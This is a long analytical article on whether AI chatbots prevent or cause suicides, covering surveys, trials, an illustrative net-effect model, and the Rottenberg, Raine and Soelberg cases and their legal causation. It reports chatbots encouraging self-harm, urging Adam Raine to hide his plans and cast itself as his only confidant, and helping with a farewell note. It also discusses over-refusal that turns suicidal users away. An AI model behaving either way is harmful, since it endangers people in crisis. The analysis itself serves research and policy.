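The best-known figure for lives saved comes from a survey conducted in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Thirty of them volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

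Thirty of the 1,006 students, or 3 per cent, credited Replika with helping them when they were suicidal. The share of suicidal students who did so is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 1,006 had been suicidal. It would be half if 60 had been, and one in ten if 300 had been. More students might also have reported such help if the survey had asked about it.

Maples and colleagues emailed people on a list of Replika's users, offered a $20 gift card and accepted only those who had used the app for more than a month. This excluded anyone who had quit after a bad first week, as well as anyone who had died. The study also had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use the app. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for more research before anyone draws conclusions.

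Replika in 2021 was also an unusual product. It combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists had written, and it referred users to a crisis line when they typed certain words about suicide. The survey therefore provides little evidence about ChatGPT or today's Replika.

Others have repeated the figure without some of these limits. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review from June 2026, attributes the 3 per cent to "Replika users" but omits that they were students who had kept the app for at least a month. The review presents the figure alongside another study's finding that none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, because a chatbot that fails a clinical checklist may still keep a lonely student company until a crisis passes.

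### A survey of people at higher risk

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 51.5 per cent had had suicidal thoughts in that time. The survey named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Character.AI and Replika among its examples of chatbots, but the researchers did not separate the results by product.

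Three quarters of the participants said the conversations were helpful often or very often, and only 3.0 per cent said they were harmful that often. Yet 54.0 per cent of the whole sample had received at least one kind of reply that the researchers class as facilitating harm. In these replies, the chatbot encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the user from talking to other people, or reinforced a groundless belief. Among participants who had thought about killing themselves, the figure was 66.7 per cent.

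Participants with a history of suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as other participants but more harm. Chatbots may handle conversations with these users worse, or these users may raise more dangerous subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Deep distress may also change how people remember a reply. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Two survey questions came close to asking about prevention. Of the 107 participants who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them, 65 said a chatbot helped with this often or almost every time. For the other 42, it helped less often or not at all. No other goal had a larger gap between its importance and the help people got.

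Another question was whether people had delayed or avoided acting on such urges during or after conversations. Varadarajan and colleagues had 98 answers but do not report how many people agreed. People whose chatbots helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match). Because the question covered self-harm as well as suicide, people who agreed had not necessarily been close to death.

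In a smaller study, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety about chatbots in general. Participants were less inclined to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. After adjusting for each person's overall willingness to seek help, the researchers found that those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends. The study measured intentions, so it cannot show whether anyone benefited, but some conversations with chatbots may replace conversations with friends, which would reduce any benefit.

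### What the trials measured

A randomised trial could show whether users fare better than similar people without the chatbot. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), it enrolled 210 people and found significant improvements in depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. The 106 people who used Therabot all had a diagnosis or elevated risk in one of these areas. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that they trusted it about as much as they would a human professional.

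These results do not show that Therabot prevents suicide, and they show even less about ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design as a treatment. Varadarajan and colleagues note that such trials tend to exclude people at high risk. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a December 2025 meta-analysis of randomised trials, lists depression, anxiety, distress and stress among its outcomes, but not suicidal thoughts. There seems to be no published randomised trial showing that a general-purpose chatbot reduces suicidal thoughts or suicides.

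Researchers may already hold some of the missing data. The last question on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. If a trial's published results include only the total score, readers can't tell whether answers to that question changed. Researchers who used the questionnaire could report those answers separately with little extra work, though the results wouldn't be very informative if the trial had excluded everyone at high risk.

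Even products built for suicidal users lack evidence that they make those users safer. In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe Mind Guardian, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, and conclude that it can provide effective support to people with suicidal thoughts. Twenty psychology professionals tried the chatbot and rated its suggestions 6.13 out of 7 for helpfulness. That rating shows that experts liked the replies, but it doesn't measure the effect on people in danger.

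### Testing stories of rescue

Stories of rescue deserve the same scrutiny as stories of harm, most obviously because only living people can tell them. Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*, a November 2025 article, describes a survey of people aged 12 to 21 in which 92.7 per cent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful. A few missing deaths would hardly change that percentage, but a survey of this kind cannot be used to compare rescues with deaths, because people who died cannot answer it.

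Crises also often pass without help. By Litman's estimate, nearly everyone at high risk survives the next couple of years, and many of the survivors will have confided in someone or something. A person who writes to a chatbot at midnight and feels calmer by 2 a.m. may credit the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway. But if the urge to act will fade within hours, a chatbot could save a life merely by keeping the person occupied until then.

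Preventing a suicide attempt also usually does not prevent a death, because most people survive an attempt. If half of the 30 students would have made an attempt without Replika, and one attempt in 20 is fatal, the app would have prevented 15 attempts and, on average, 0.75 deaths. That would still be a considerable benefit, but 30 stories of rescue should not be counted as equal to 30 deaths.

Grateful users are also more likely to come forward in some places than in others. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes praise from a Reddit forum for people who use ChatGPT as therapy, where users who found it useless have little reason to stay. The article also includes a bereaved woman's account of how ChatGPT helped her survive, a Boston Globe interview and the 30 Replika users. All three also appear in Freedenthal's article, so adding up the rescues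 in both would count them twice. Freedenthal warns that such accounts are only anecdotes, and mentions a viral story, which turned out to be a hoax, about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack.

Reports of harm from living users have similar weaknesses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review published in September 2026, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. A chatbot may have told some of them outright to do so, while others may have mistaken clumsy sympathy for encouragement. Without seeing the logs, a reader has no good reason to accept this figure and dismiss the 92.7 per cent who found chatbots helpful, or to do the opposite.

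Living users are easier to study because researchers can question them and ask for their logs. If a user says that a chatbot stopped her from attempting suicide, her messages may show whether she had stated a plan and a time before the reply she credits. Such a message would be far better evidence than her memory a year later, which her survival may have altered, but it would not prove that she would have died without the reply.

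Rescues also go unreported. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, some participants judged themselves harshly for relying on a chatbot or worried that others would. People who are ashamed of having needed a chatbot may never tell anyone that it helped. The known rescues are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative part of the total, as the known deaths are.

### Deaths averted minus deaths added

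A chatbot's net effect on suicide is the number of deaths it averts minus the number it adds. Suppose that *N* users are suicidal and that each has a probability *r* of dying within a year if there is no chatbot. A share *h* of them get useful help, which lowers their risk by a proportion *a*. Another share *b* get a bad reply, which raises their risk by a proportion *c*. The net number of deaths averted is then

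*N* × *r* × (*h* × *a* − *b* × *c*)

In an invented example, a chatbot has one million suicidal users, of whom 2,000 would die within the year without it, so *r* is 0.2 per cent. The chatbot gives useful help to 30 per cent of the users and lowers their risk by 10 per cent, so 60 of the 600 in that group who would have died survive. It gives bad replies to 5 per cent of the users and raises their risk by half, so 50 die in addition to the 100 in that group who would have died anyway. Overall, the chatbot prevents a net 10 deaths.

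The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Deaths averted | Deaths added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 60 | 50 | 10 fewer deaths |
| Useful help lowers risk by 5% instead of 10% | 30 | 50 | 20 more deaths |
| Users who get bad replies were already at twice the average risk | 60 | 100 | 40 more deaths |
| Another 200,000 users confide in the chatbot instead of a person, which raises their risk by 5% | 60 | 70 | 10 more deaths |
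| Bad replies reach 2% of users instead of 5% | 60 | 20 | 40 fewer deaths |

Small changes to any of these quantities can turn a benefit into a harm, and researchers have measured none of them for any chatbot. There is some reason to worry about the third row, since survey respondents who had been suicidal reported more harmful replies. The fourth row depends on what users would have done without a chatbot. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3 per cent said that AI was the only support they used for their mental health, and 70 per cent of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers could not tell whether chatbots had replaced other support or filled a gap where there was none.

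With the starting figures, 150 people die after a bad reply. Investigators could find their logs but could not tell which 50 would otherwise have lived. Nobody could list the 60 people the chatbot saved. A newspaper could therefore report all 150 deaths accurately and still mislead readers about whether the chatbot did more harm than good.

Even a very large trial could not detect so small a net effect. Researchers would need more than 300 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2,000 deaths per million to 1,990 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large effect on people at high risk would be easier to detect. If 3.5 per cent of them die over two years and a chatbot cuts that by a fifth, nearly 10,000 people in each group would be enough.

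That is still an enormous trial by the standards of suicide research. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*, a 2026 meta-analysis of other kinds of help for people who have harmed themselves, found 60 randomised trials with 22,654 participants in total, but only six to eight of the trials could be combined at each follow-up to estimate the effect on deaths. Averted deaths are therefore hard to count for other kinds of help too, and this difficulty does not show that chatbots avert none.

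### Whether benefits excuse failures

The software engineer who showed ChatGPT her farewell note asks whether AI is quietly preventing far more deaths than it causes. If so, that would be a strong reason not to take it away from the people who depend on it. Withdrawing the chatbot in the starting example would prevent 50 deaths and cause 60. Regulators considering a ban, an age limit or a restriction on conversations about suicide need at least rough estimates of both numbers.

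Lives saved in other conversations do not excuse a harmful reply, because the chatbot could have saved those people without giving it. Earlier hotline warnings do not excuse it either. In the last row of the table, bad replies reach 2 per cent of users instead of 5, and the chatbot still saves the same 60 people, while 30 others also survive.

This answer depends on whether a developer can remove the fault and keep the benefit, which is almost certainly possible for the worst replies. Nobody has explained how praising suicide to one user would help a chatbot comfort another. Freedenthal writes in Speaking of Suicide that people can and should expect chatbots never to give such replies, but that even a chatbot that met this standard could not prevent every death. About one in ten Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before, and their deaths alone are not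 evidence that the professional did something wrong.

Other faults are harder to separate from what users value. ChatGPT answered the software engineer's note warmly and used details from earlier conversations. It was also warm, and appealed to its knowledge of the user, when it claimed to know Adam Raine better than his brother did. A developer that removed the memory and the warmth might prevent replies like the one to Raine but also lose replies like the one to the engineer.

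In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots helped them organise their thoughts reported better outcomes, while people whose chatbots agreed with everything they said reported worse ones. Users relied more heavily on chatbots that acted like a human therapist, promised confidentiality or urged them to keep talking. These are correlations in one survey, but they suggest that a chatbot could be useful without flattering its users or trying to keep them in the conversation.

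If a chatbot's fault cannot be separated from its benefit, a company can reasonably defend the design by pointing to the people it helps. The company would have to show that it had looked for a safer design and that the benefit exists. Thirty testimonies or a high satisfaction score would not be enough to show the benefit, for the same reasons that a few dozen lawsuits do not establish how often a chatbot does harm.

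### What stricter refusals can cost

A developer can reduce bad replies by making its chatbot refuse more often, but refusals can also hurt people. Freedenthal describes someone who works up the nerve to say they want to die and finds that the listener will not discuss it. In a comment on her article, a reader says he turned to Google's Gemini after losing his wife and falling out with his family, and it gave him only the number of a hotline he already distrusted.

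A model can also disengage without openly refusing. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), mental health practitioners helped assess OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. The model appeared to disengage as users disclosed more risk factors for suicide, and it often failed to acknowledge what they had disclosed. The study covers only this model and did not test whether such replies make anyone more likely to die.

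People at higher risk seem to have a weaker preference for being referred to someone else. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says he is thinking about killing himself. From the rankings they calculated a score from −3, for keeping the conversation going, to +3, for giving crisis resources or connecting the user to a person. The score averaged +1.30 among people without recent suicidal thoughts and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk, so the second group was close to indifferent. Overall, participants gave the highest rank to a reply that acknowledges the user and then gives crisis resources.

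The reasons people gave are worth taking seriously, even though preferences are a poor guide to safety because a person in crisis may not want what would protect them. One in five had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if a hospital admitted her. A chatbot could help her work out who might stay with him, which a hotline number does not do.

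Referrals to professionals or crisis services were common in the survey, and nearly everyone who had received one approved of them. People who received them more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional or delay acting on an urge, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Users whose chatbots more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted. The odds roughly doubled with each step up the survey's frequency scale. The suggestions may have worked, or chatbots may make them more often to people who have mentioned a friend.

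Connecting a user with a human is also difficult. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a system in which clinicians tried to contact users of Sona, a wellness chatbot, who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The clinicians made their first attempt within 12 minutes on average. They reached 31 per cent of those users in the first phase and 42.4 per cent in the second, although the users had joined a study and knew that someone might call. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the calls reduced risk. For the users the clinicians did not reach, who were the majority, the chatbot's reply may have been the only response they got at the time.

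Techdirt argues that companies afraid of being sued over a bad conversation might end every conversation about suicide. The article points out that social media companies made such discussions harder to find under similar pressure. A reader with first-aid training objects in the comments that a careful amateur should refer people to someone better qualified. The article concedes that new laws have not yet stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, so its warning is still a prediction.

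The prediction is plausible partly because the harm from a refusal is hard to see. If a chatbot turns a user away and he dies, his log may end with a polite apology and a hotline number. That would not look damning to a relative, a lawyer or a reporter, so the death would probably never become a known case. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore rather its chatbot refused too often than too rarely, even if more people died as a result.

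The harm a refusal does depends on what the chatbot refuses. A chatbot that withholds information about methods from a suicidal user can still ask what has happened and who could come over. Refusing to talk about suicide at all prevents helpful replies as well as dangerous ones. In the invented example, suppose that a strict filter cuts the share of users who get bad replies from 5 to 2 per cent but also blocks some useful conversations, lowering the share who get useful help from 30 per cent. The filter saves lives overall as long as useful help still reaches more than 15 per cent of users. If it reaches fewer, more people die than before, even though their logs contain fewer replies that anyone would condemn.

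## Whether the conversation caused the death

Even an exact count of the deaths a chatbot adds would not show who would otherwise have lived. Bereaved families and courts want to know whether the chatbot caused one particular death. The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people often disagree about a death because they are imagining different alternatives to what happened.

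### Four alternatives to the reply

The woman discussed earlier told a chatbot that her family would be better off without her, and it replied that she knew her family best. Her sister might believe that the reply caused her death, while the developer insists that it changed nothing. Neither claim means much until the person making it says what the woman would have had instead of that reply.

| Instead of the reply she got | What the comparison tests | Why she might have died anyway |
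|---|---|---|
| A better reply from the same chatbot | The effect of the fault in the reply | She had already decided and would have ignored it |
| A refusal to discuss suicide | The effect of discussing it at all | She might have felt rejected and told nobody else |
| A search engine | The effect of a conversation, as opposed to information | She would have found much the same information |
| A person she told | The effect of the chatbot taking a person's place | That person might have missed the danger |

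Whether a chatbot's reply caused a user's death depends on what the reply is compared with. If the user would have lived after a better reply but would still have died with only a search engine, her sister is right that the reply caused her death, even though the developer is also right that she would have been no safer without its product.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. An engineer rewriting the chatbot's replies needs the first comparison, while a parent deciding whether a teenager should have a chatbot at all needs the last two. In a negligence case, a court compares what the company did with what a careful company would have done, so the usual alternative is a safer version of the same chatbot.

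LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that on 30 March Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life, that he died 23 days later, and that his mother faults ChatGPT for never warning her in that time. She is instead comparing ChatGPT with a chatbot that alerts parents, so her argument could succeed even if every reply he received had been faultless.

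### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found her ChatGPT log. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared nearly 1,800 pages of it with NPR. Rottenberg's parents did not sue, and Reiley and several reporters, rather than lawyers, chose the published excerpts.

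NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that Sophie mostly used the chatbot for tasks such as recipes and job applications. In the autumn of 2024 she also pasted in a prompt from Reddit that made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. The prompt included an instruction not to refer her to outside professionals, according to The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). Scripps News reported that ChatGPT appeared to have followed this instruction, but the excerpts NPR printed contradict this. When Sophie disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT gave her a six-step plan that began with seeking professional help and included the 988 line.

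In early November, Sophie wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but did not want to, because it would destroy her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone immediately, according to Reiley's New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Sophie later asked for help with a farewell note, which ChatGPT refused twice before agreeing the third time. NPR reports that ChatGPT wrote the note, while Reiley told The Times that Sophie had supplied her own thoughts and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them so that they would hurt her parents less.

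A better reply was possible. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said she would have asked when the thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before, and explored why Sophie did not want to tell her therapist. Reiley thinks her daughter found the long lists of advice easy to ignore. These criticisms show how far the replies fell short of good therapy, but not that good therapy would have saved Sophie's life.

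A third refusal to help with the note might have changed little, since she could have written one herself. But she had said she was staying alive to spare her family pain, and a letter meant to ease that pain might have weakened this reason, though nothing published shows that it did.

ChatGPT was easy to replace as a source of information, because Sophie was also searching Google about suicide. Reiley's argument is about the last comparison in the table, in which Sophie tells a person.

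### Did the chatbot take the place of people?

Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter Sophie's death. But Reiley thinks that without ChatGPT there would probably have been "more spillover into her relationships with real people", and that Sophie might be alive. Nine months earlier Reiley had been less sure, telling Scripps News that "we won't and can't know" whether Sophie would have been more inclined to confide in a person.

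The claim is that Sophie would have told people more without ChatGPT, and that telling them would have kept her alive. She wrote to ChatGPT that she was not being truthful with her therapist, had not told anyone about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to. This fits the first part of the claim, but someone determined to tell nobody, who would otherwise have kept a diary, could have written the same thing.

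A list she gave her parents is better evidence, because it doesn't require guessing whom she would otherwise have confided in. In early 2025 they asked her to write down what she would do for herself each day. She came back with a thoughtful plan that ChatGPT had generated, and they took it as a sign of recovery. The chatbot had made her seem better than she was to the two people best placed to help.

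Other facts count against the claim. ChatGPT told her several times to talk to people. She may have hidden her thoughts from her therapist because she feared being hospitalized against her will, as Reiley herself suggests. In an interview with RNZ, *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, Reiley points out that a human therapist who hears of a definite plan has to act on it. That duty makes it safer to tell a therapist, but it also gives patients a reason not to. People concealed suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month.

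Sophie also told her parents that she was suicidal, when she called them in an acute crisis in December 2024. NPR's headline leaves this out, and Scripps News reported that nobody had known. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, and her mother brought her home and found her support, and she died about seven weeks later. This weakens the second part of the claim, because the people closest to her had learned of the danger and could not prevent her death. It does not refute that part, because Sophie assured them that the crisis had passed, and they did not know that she had told ChatGPT of a plan a month before the crisis.

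A much better test would compare a dated log with her text messages, calls and therapy notes. The claim would be stronger if she confided less in friends as she wrote more to Harry, or if she had been about to tell someone and dropped the idea after a reply from Harry. It would be weaker if she had hidden troubles from the same people before she had the chatbot. Reiley told The Times that the messages have no dates, but OpenAI's records presumably do.

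Evidence from many users would help too. If ChatGPT normally takes the place of human listeners for people who confide in it, calls and texts to crisis lines should rise when it stops working for several hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets users name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify after its staff review a worrying conversation. NPR reports that OpenAI released no figures on the feature's use. Sophie would have had to name someone in advance, when she wanted nobody to know.

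### What relatives can reconstruct

Researchers collect evidence from outside the log through a *psychological autopsy*. They interview relatives, friends and doctors and gather medical and other records to reconstruct the person's last months. Edwin Shneidman, Norman Farberow and Robert Litman developed the method in Los Angeles in the late 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unexplained deaths were suicides.

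Such an inquiry can uncover a previous attempt, a debt, heavy drinking or a change of medication, and establish whom the person told. A chat log may contain none of this. In a 2003 review of psychological autopsies, Cavanagh and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of people who died by suicide had had a mental disorder, against 27 per cent of the comparison groups. Because an illness can go undiagnosed, a family's report that a teenager had no history of illness, as in the Habib case, is worth checking.

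But hindsight may have inflated the 90 per cent figure. Hjelmeland and colleagues argued in 2012 that relatives cannot reliably answer many of the diagnostic questions because they concern another person's inner experience. A brother who knows about the suicide may remember a quiet winter as depression.

Grief can distort relatives' testimony in either direction. Some relatives look for a cause outside the family, and a chatbot is an obvious one. Others blame themselves and recall every sign they think they missed, which helps the company's defence. Relatives who are suing also have money at stake. Some researchers compare suicides with accidental deaths, so that both sets of relatives are bereaved. This reduces the bias from grief, but the relatives still know whether the death was a suicide.

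Reading the log changes what relatives remember. Until July 2025, Reiley and Sophie's friend searched her journals and voice memos without knowing that Harry existed. An interviewer who met them that spring could have recorded how open they thought Sophie had been, before they found a new explanation in the 1,800-page log. When possible, investigators should interview relatives before showing them the log.

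### The dispute over Adam Raine

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's death had other causes. Claims Journal reports that the company's court filing cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and ignored cries for help. Thubron adds in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the thoughts began at age 11, and that Adam reported taking a higher dose of a medication that made him suicidal. All of this comes from Adam's own messages. Medical records could confirm the dose and its timing, and interviews could test the rest.

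If the thoughts did begin at 11, he had lived with them for about five years, so they had not been enough to kill him by themselves. They put him at higher risk with or without ChatGPT, and they would also have made a harmful reply more dangerous to him than to most teenagers. His earlier condition and the replies could both be but-for causes, if he would have lived had either one been absent.

Adam's family accuses ChatGPT of "drawing him away from his real-life support system", according to the complaint as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes a further allegation that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. The most specific allegation, in Orlins' summary of the complaint, is that Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him,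 and ChatGPT asked him not to.

That exchange is better evidence about cause than any of the totals the two sides have published. It shows what Adam was considering, who would have seen it and what he hoped they would do. But encouragement from ChatGPT would have saved him only if he had then left the sign out, someone had noticed it in time, and their response had kept him alive. Suppose the chances of these steps were 60, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming the previous step had happened. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 21 per cent chance that encouragement would have saved him.

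Three missed chances of 21 per cent each would combine to about 51 per cent (1 − 0.79³) if they were independent. They probably would not be, because a family that overlooked one sign might overlook the next. If people had ignored Adam's earlier cries for help, as OpenAI stresses, the 70 per cent figure is too high. But a boy who wants his family to find a sign has not given up on them, so advice to hide it may have kept him from seeking help in a way he was still willing to try.

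The family also alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical help. OpenAI could answer that he would have found the same information elsewhere. Bursztajn, Gutheil and colleagues (1988), in *"Magical Thinking," Suicide, and Malpractice Litigation*, warn that judges and jurors focus on the means of death and reason that the person would be alive "if only" someone had taken one precaution. They describe a New York court that held a state hospital negligent because staff had not found what a patient used to kill himself. An appeal court reversed the decision, partly because nobody could have watched him every minute.

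The warning applies to chat logs, in which a reader can find hundreds of "if only" moments. But Bursztajn and colleagues make their own counterfactual assumption in another example, that a patient without access to one means of suicide would have used another. Research on restricting access to means has since shown that many people do not switch, so this assumption also needs evidence.

Techdirt argues that anyone who blames a chatbot is assuming that the person's despair would have disappeared without it, and that no evidence supports this. But a but-for claim requires only that the person would not have died when they did without the chatbot, even if their despair had continued. The article describes a woman whose suicidal crisis came on within hours and whom no psychiatrist could have warned. An interruption stopped her attempt, and nine years later she was alive to talk about it.

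### From a group's risk to one person's death

In disputes about drugs and chemicals, experts sometimes estimate how likely it is that an exposure caused one person's illness from its effect on a group. They start with the *relative risk* (RR), the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. The *probability of causation* is then

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 20 in every 10,000 suicidal users would die within a year after acceptable replies. If bad replies raise this to 30, the relative risk is 1.5. Ten of the 30 deaths are extra, so the probability that the replies caused a given one of the 30 is a third. If bad replies raise the number to 40, the relative risk is 2 and the probability is a half.

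A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm, which under this formula requires a relative risk above 2. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* held families to that threshold when they relied on statistics to argue that a drug caused birth defects. Nobody seems to have published a reliable relative risk of suicide for chatbot use or for bad replies, so no expert can yet put a real number into the formula.

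Even with a good estimate of the relative risk, the formula for the probability of causation can understate how often an exposure causes harm, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have shown. If bad replies led 20 people to die in June instead of December, a study covering the whole year would count no extra deaths. The relative risk would be 1 and the probability of causation would be zero, even though the replies caused all 20 people to die six months earlier.

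The formula also fails if an exposure saves some people and kills others. If conversations with a chatbot save 10 of the 20 people who would otherwise have died but cause 20 other people to die, 30 people die and the relative risk is again 1.5. The formula gives one third as the share of deaths caused by the conversations, but the true share is two thirds.

An estimate based on relative risk can also overstate the probability that the conversation caused the death, if people in deeper trouble get more bad replies. Relative risk is an average, so it may be far too low for a boy whom a chatbot told to hide his plans and far too high for someone who received one clumsy sentence.

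Research on news coverage gives some idea of how much words can influence suicide. In a 2020 review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. For those increases, the formula gives probabilities of about 12 and 23 per cent that the coverage caused a particular death. Coverage can therefore cause many deaths across a country even though, on the statistics alone, it probably did not cause any particular one. However, an earlier Austrian study by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues linked articles about people who had coped with a suicidal crisis to a fall in suicides.

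The figures don't apply directly to chatbots. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, while a chatbot responds to one person, sometimes for months, using what that person has told it, so its influence, helpful or harmful, could be much stronger. Readers also don't choose when they see news of a celebrity's death, whereas users often raise suicide with a chatbot because they are already in crisis. A simple comparison would therefore make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

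### What a California jury would decide

Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. They do not have to calculate a probability of causation. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the but-for test still applies.

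Jurors could easily confuse how much the chatbot's replies contributed to a death with how likely it is that they contributed at all. If jurors think it 60 per cent likely that the death would not have happened without the replies, the family can win even if illness and loneliness contributed more. The family should lose if jurors put that probability at only 30 per cent, however large the replies' part would have been. A relative risk of 1.5 would not raise the probability above a half on its own, but evidence about the individual, such as the sign that Adam wanted his family to find, could raise it that far.

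The comparison also depends on the legal claim. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* pleads both defective design and failure to warn. For the design claim, jurors would have to imagine Adam using a safer ChatGPT, and for the warning claim, what he or his parents would have done if OpenAI had warned them.

Defendants can argue that the suicide was an *intervening act*, a later decision that breaks the causal link between their conduct and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a suicide breaks that link in a negligence case if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. The link remains if the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control, or if the defendant meant to cause serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals that have admitted a suicidal patient usually cannot use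 this defence, because preventing the suicide was part of their job.

The *Tate* rule creates a problem for families when a log shows someone calmly planning a death over several weeks. Such a log is strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the death, but the company can use the same calm to argue that the user was in control.

OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 1988 that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A family could reply that the pastors had not encouraged him to kill himself or helped him plan it. No California court seems to have decided how either case applies to a chatbot.

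In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter, finding that her words had caused her boyfriend's suicide. He had stopped midway through his attempt, and she told him to go on. The judge relied on that instruction, not on the many earlier messages in which she had encouraged him. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The ruling came from the criminal trial of a person and does not bind a California court in a civil case, but it shows how much can depend on the timing of a single message.

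One log can raise separate questions about cause. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and in a federal suit his estate alleges that neither death would have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same issue as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide.

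### How people assign cause to a chatbot

A 2025 experiment gives some idea of how jurors might approach the question. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people online to read about a patient who contacts a mental health service on a clinician's recommendation and harms herself a few hours later. Depending on the version, a chatbot or a man on a helpline answers her, and the helper is caring, follows a script or is uncaring. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the outcome, how blameworthy that party was and how well it could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

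Participants did not rate the chatbot and the man significantly differently on cause or blame. When the helper was scripted or uncaring, they thought the man was better able to foresee the harm than the chatbot, yet they did not blame the chatbot significantly less. They blamed an uncaring man more than the person who had trained him, but did not distinguish significantly between an uncaring chatbot and its developer. That could matter in court, where the developer is the one on trial. However, only about 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

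The patient harmed herself in every version, but when the helpers were caring, participants rated them as a smaller cause and thought it more likely that she would have harmed herself anyway. In their written explanations, 24 per cent of those who read about a caring helper mentioned the patient's own part in what happened, compared with 4 per cent of those who read about an uncaring one. Qiao and colleagues suggest that participants inferred she already strongly intended to harm herself, because kindness had not stopped her.

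That inference is partly sensible, because an uncaring reply is more likely to do harm than a kind one. But the story contained no separate evidence of how determined the patient had been beforehand, so participants inferred it from their opinion of the reply. Jurors who have just read a shocking exchange may likewise decide that it caused the death before they hear anything about the rest of the person's life. After reading a gentle one, they may conclude too quickly that nothing could have helped.

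## What a published case can show about how a model behaves

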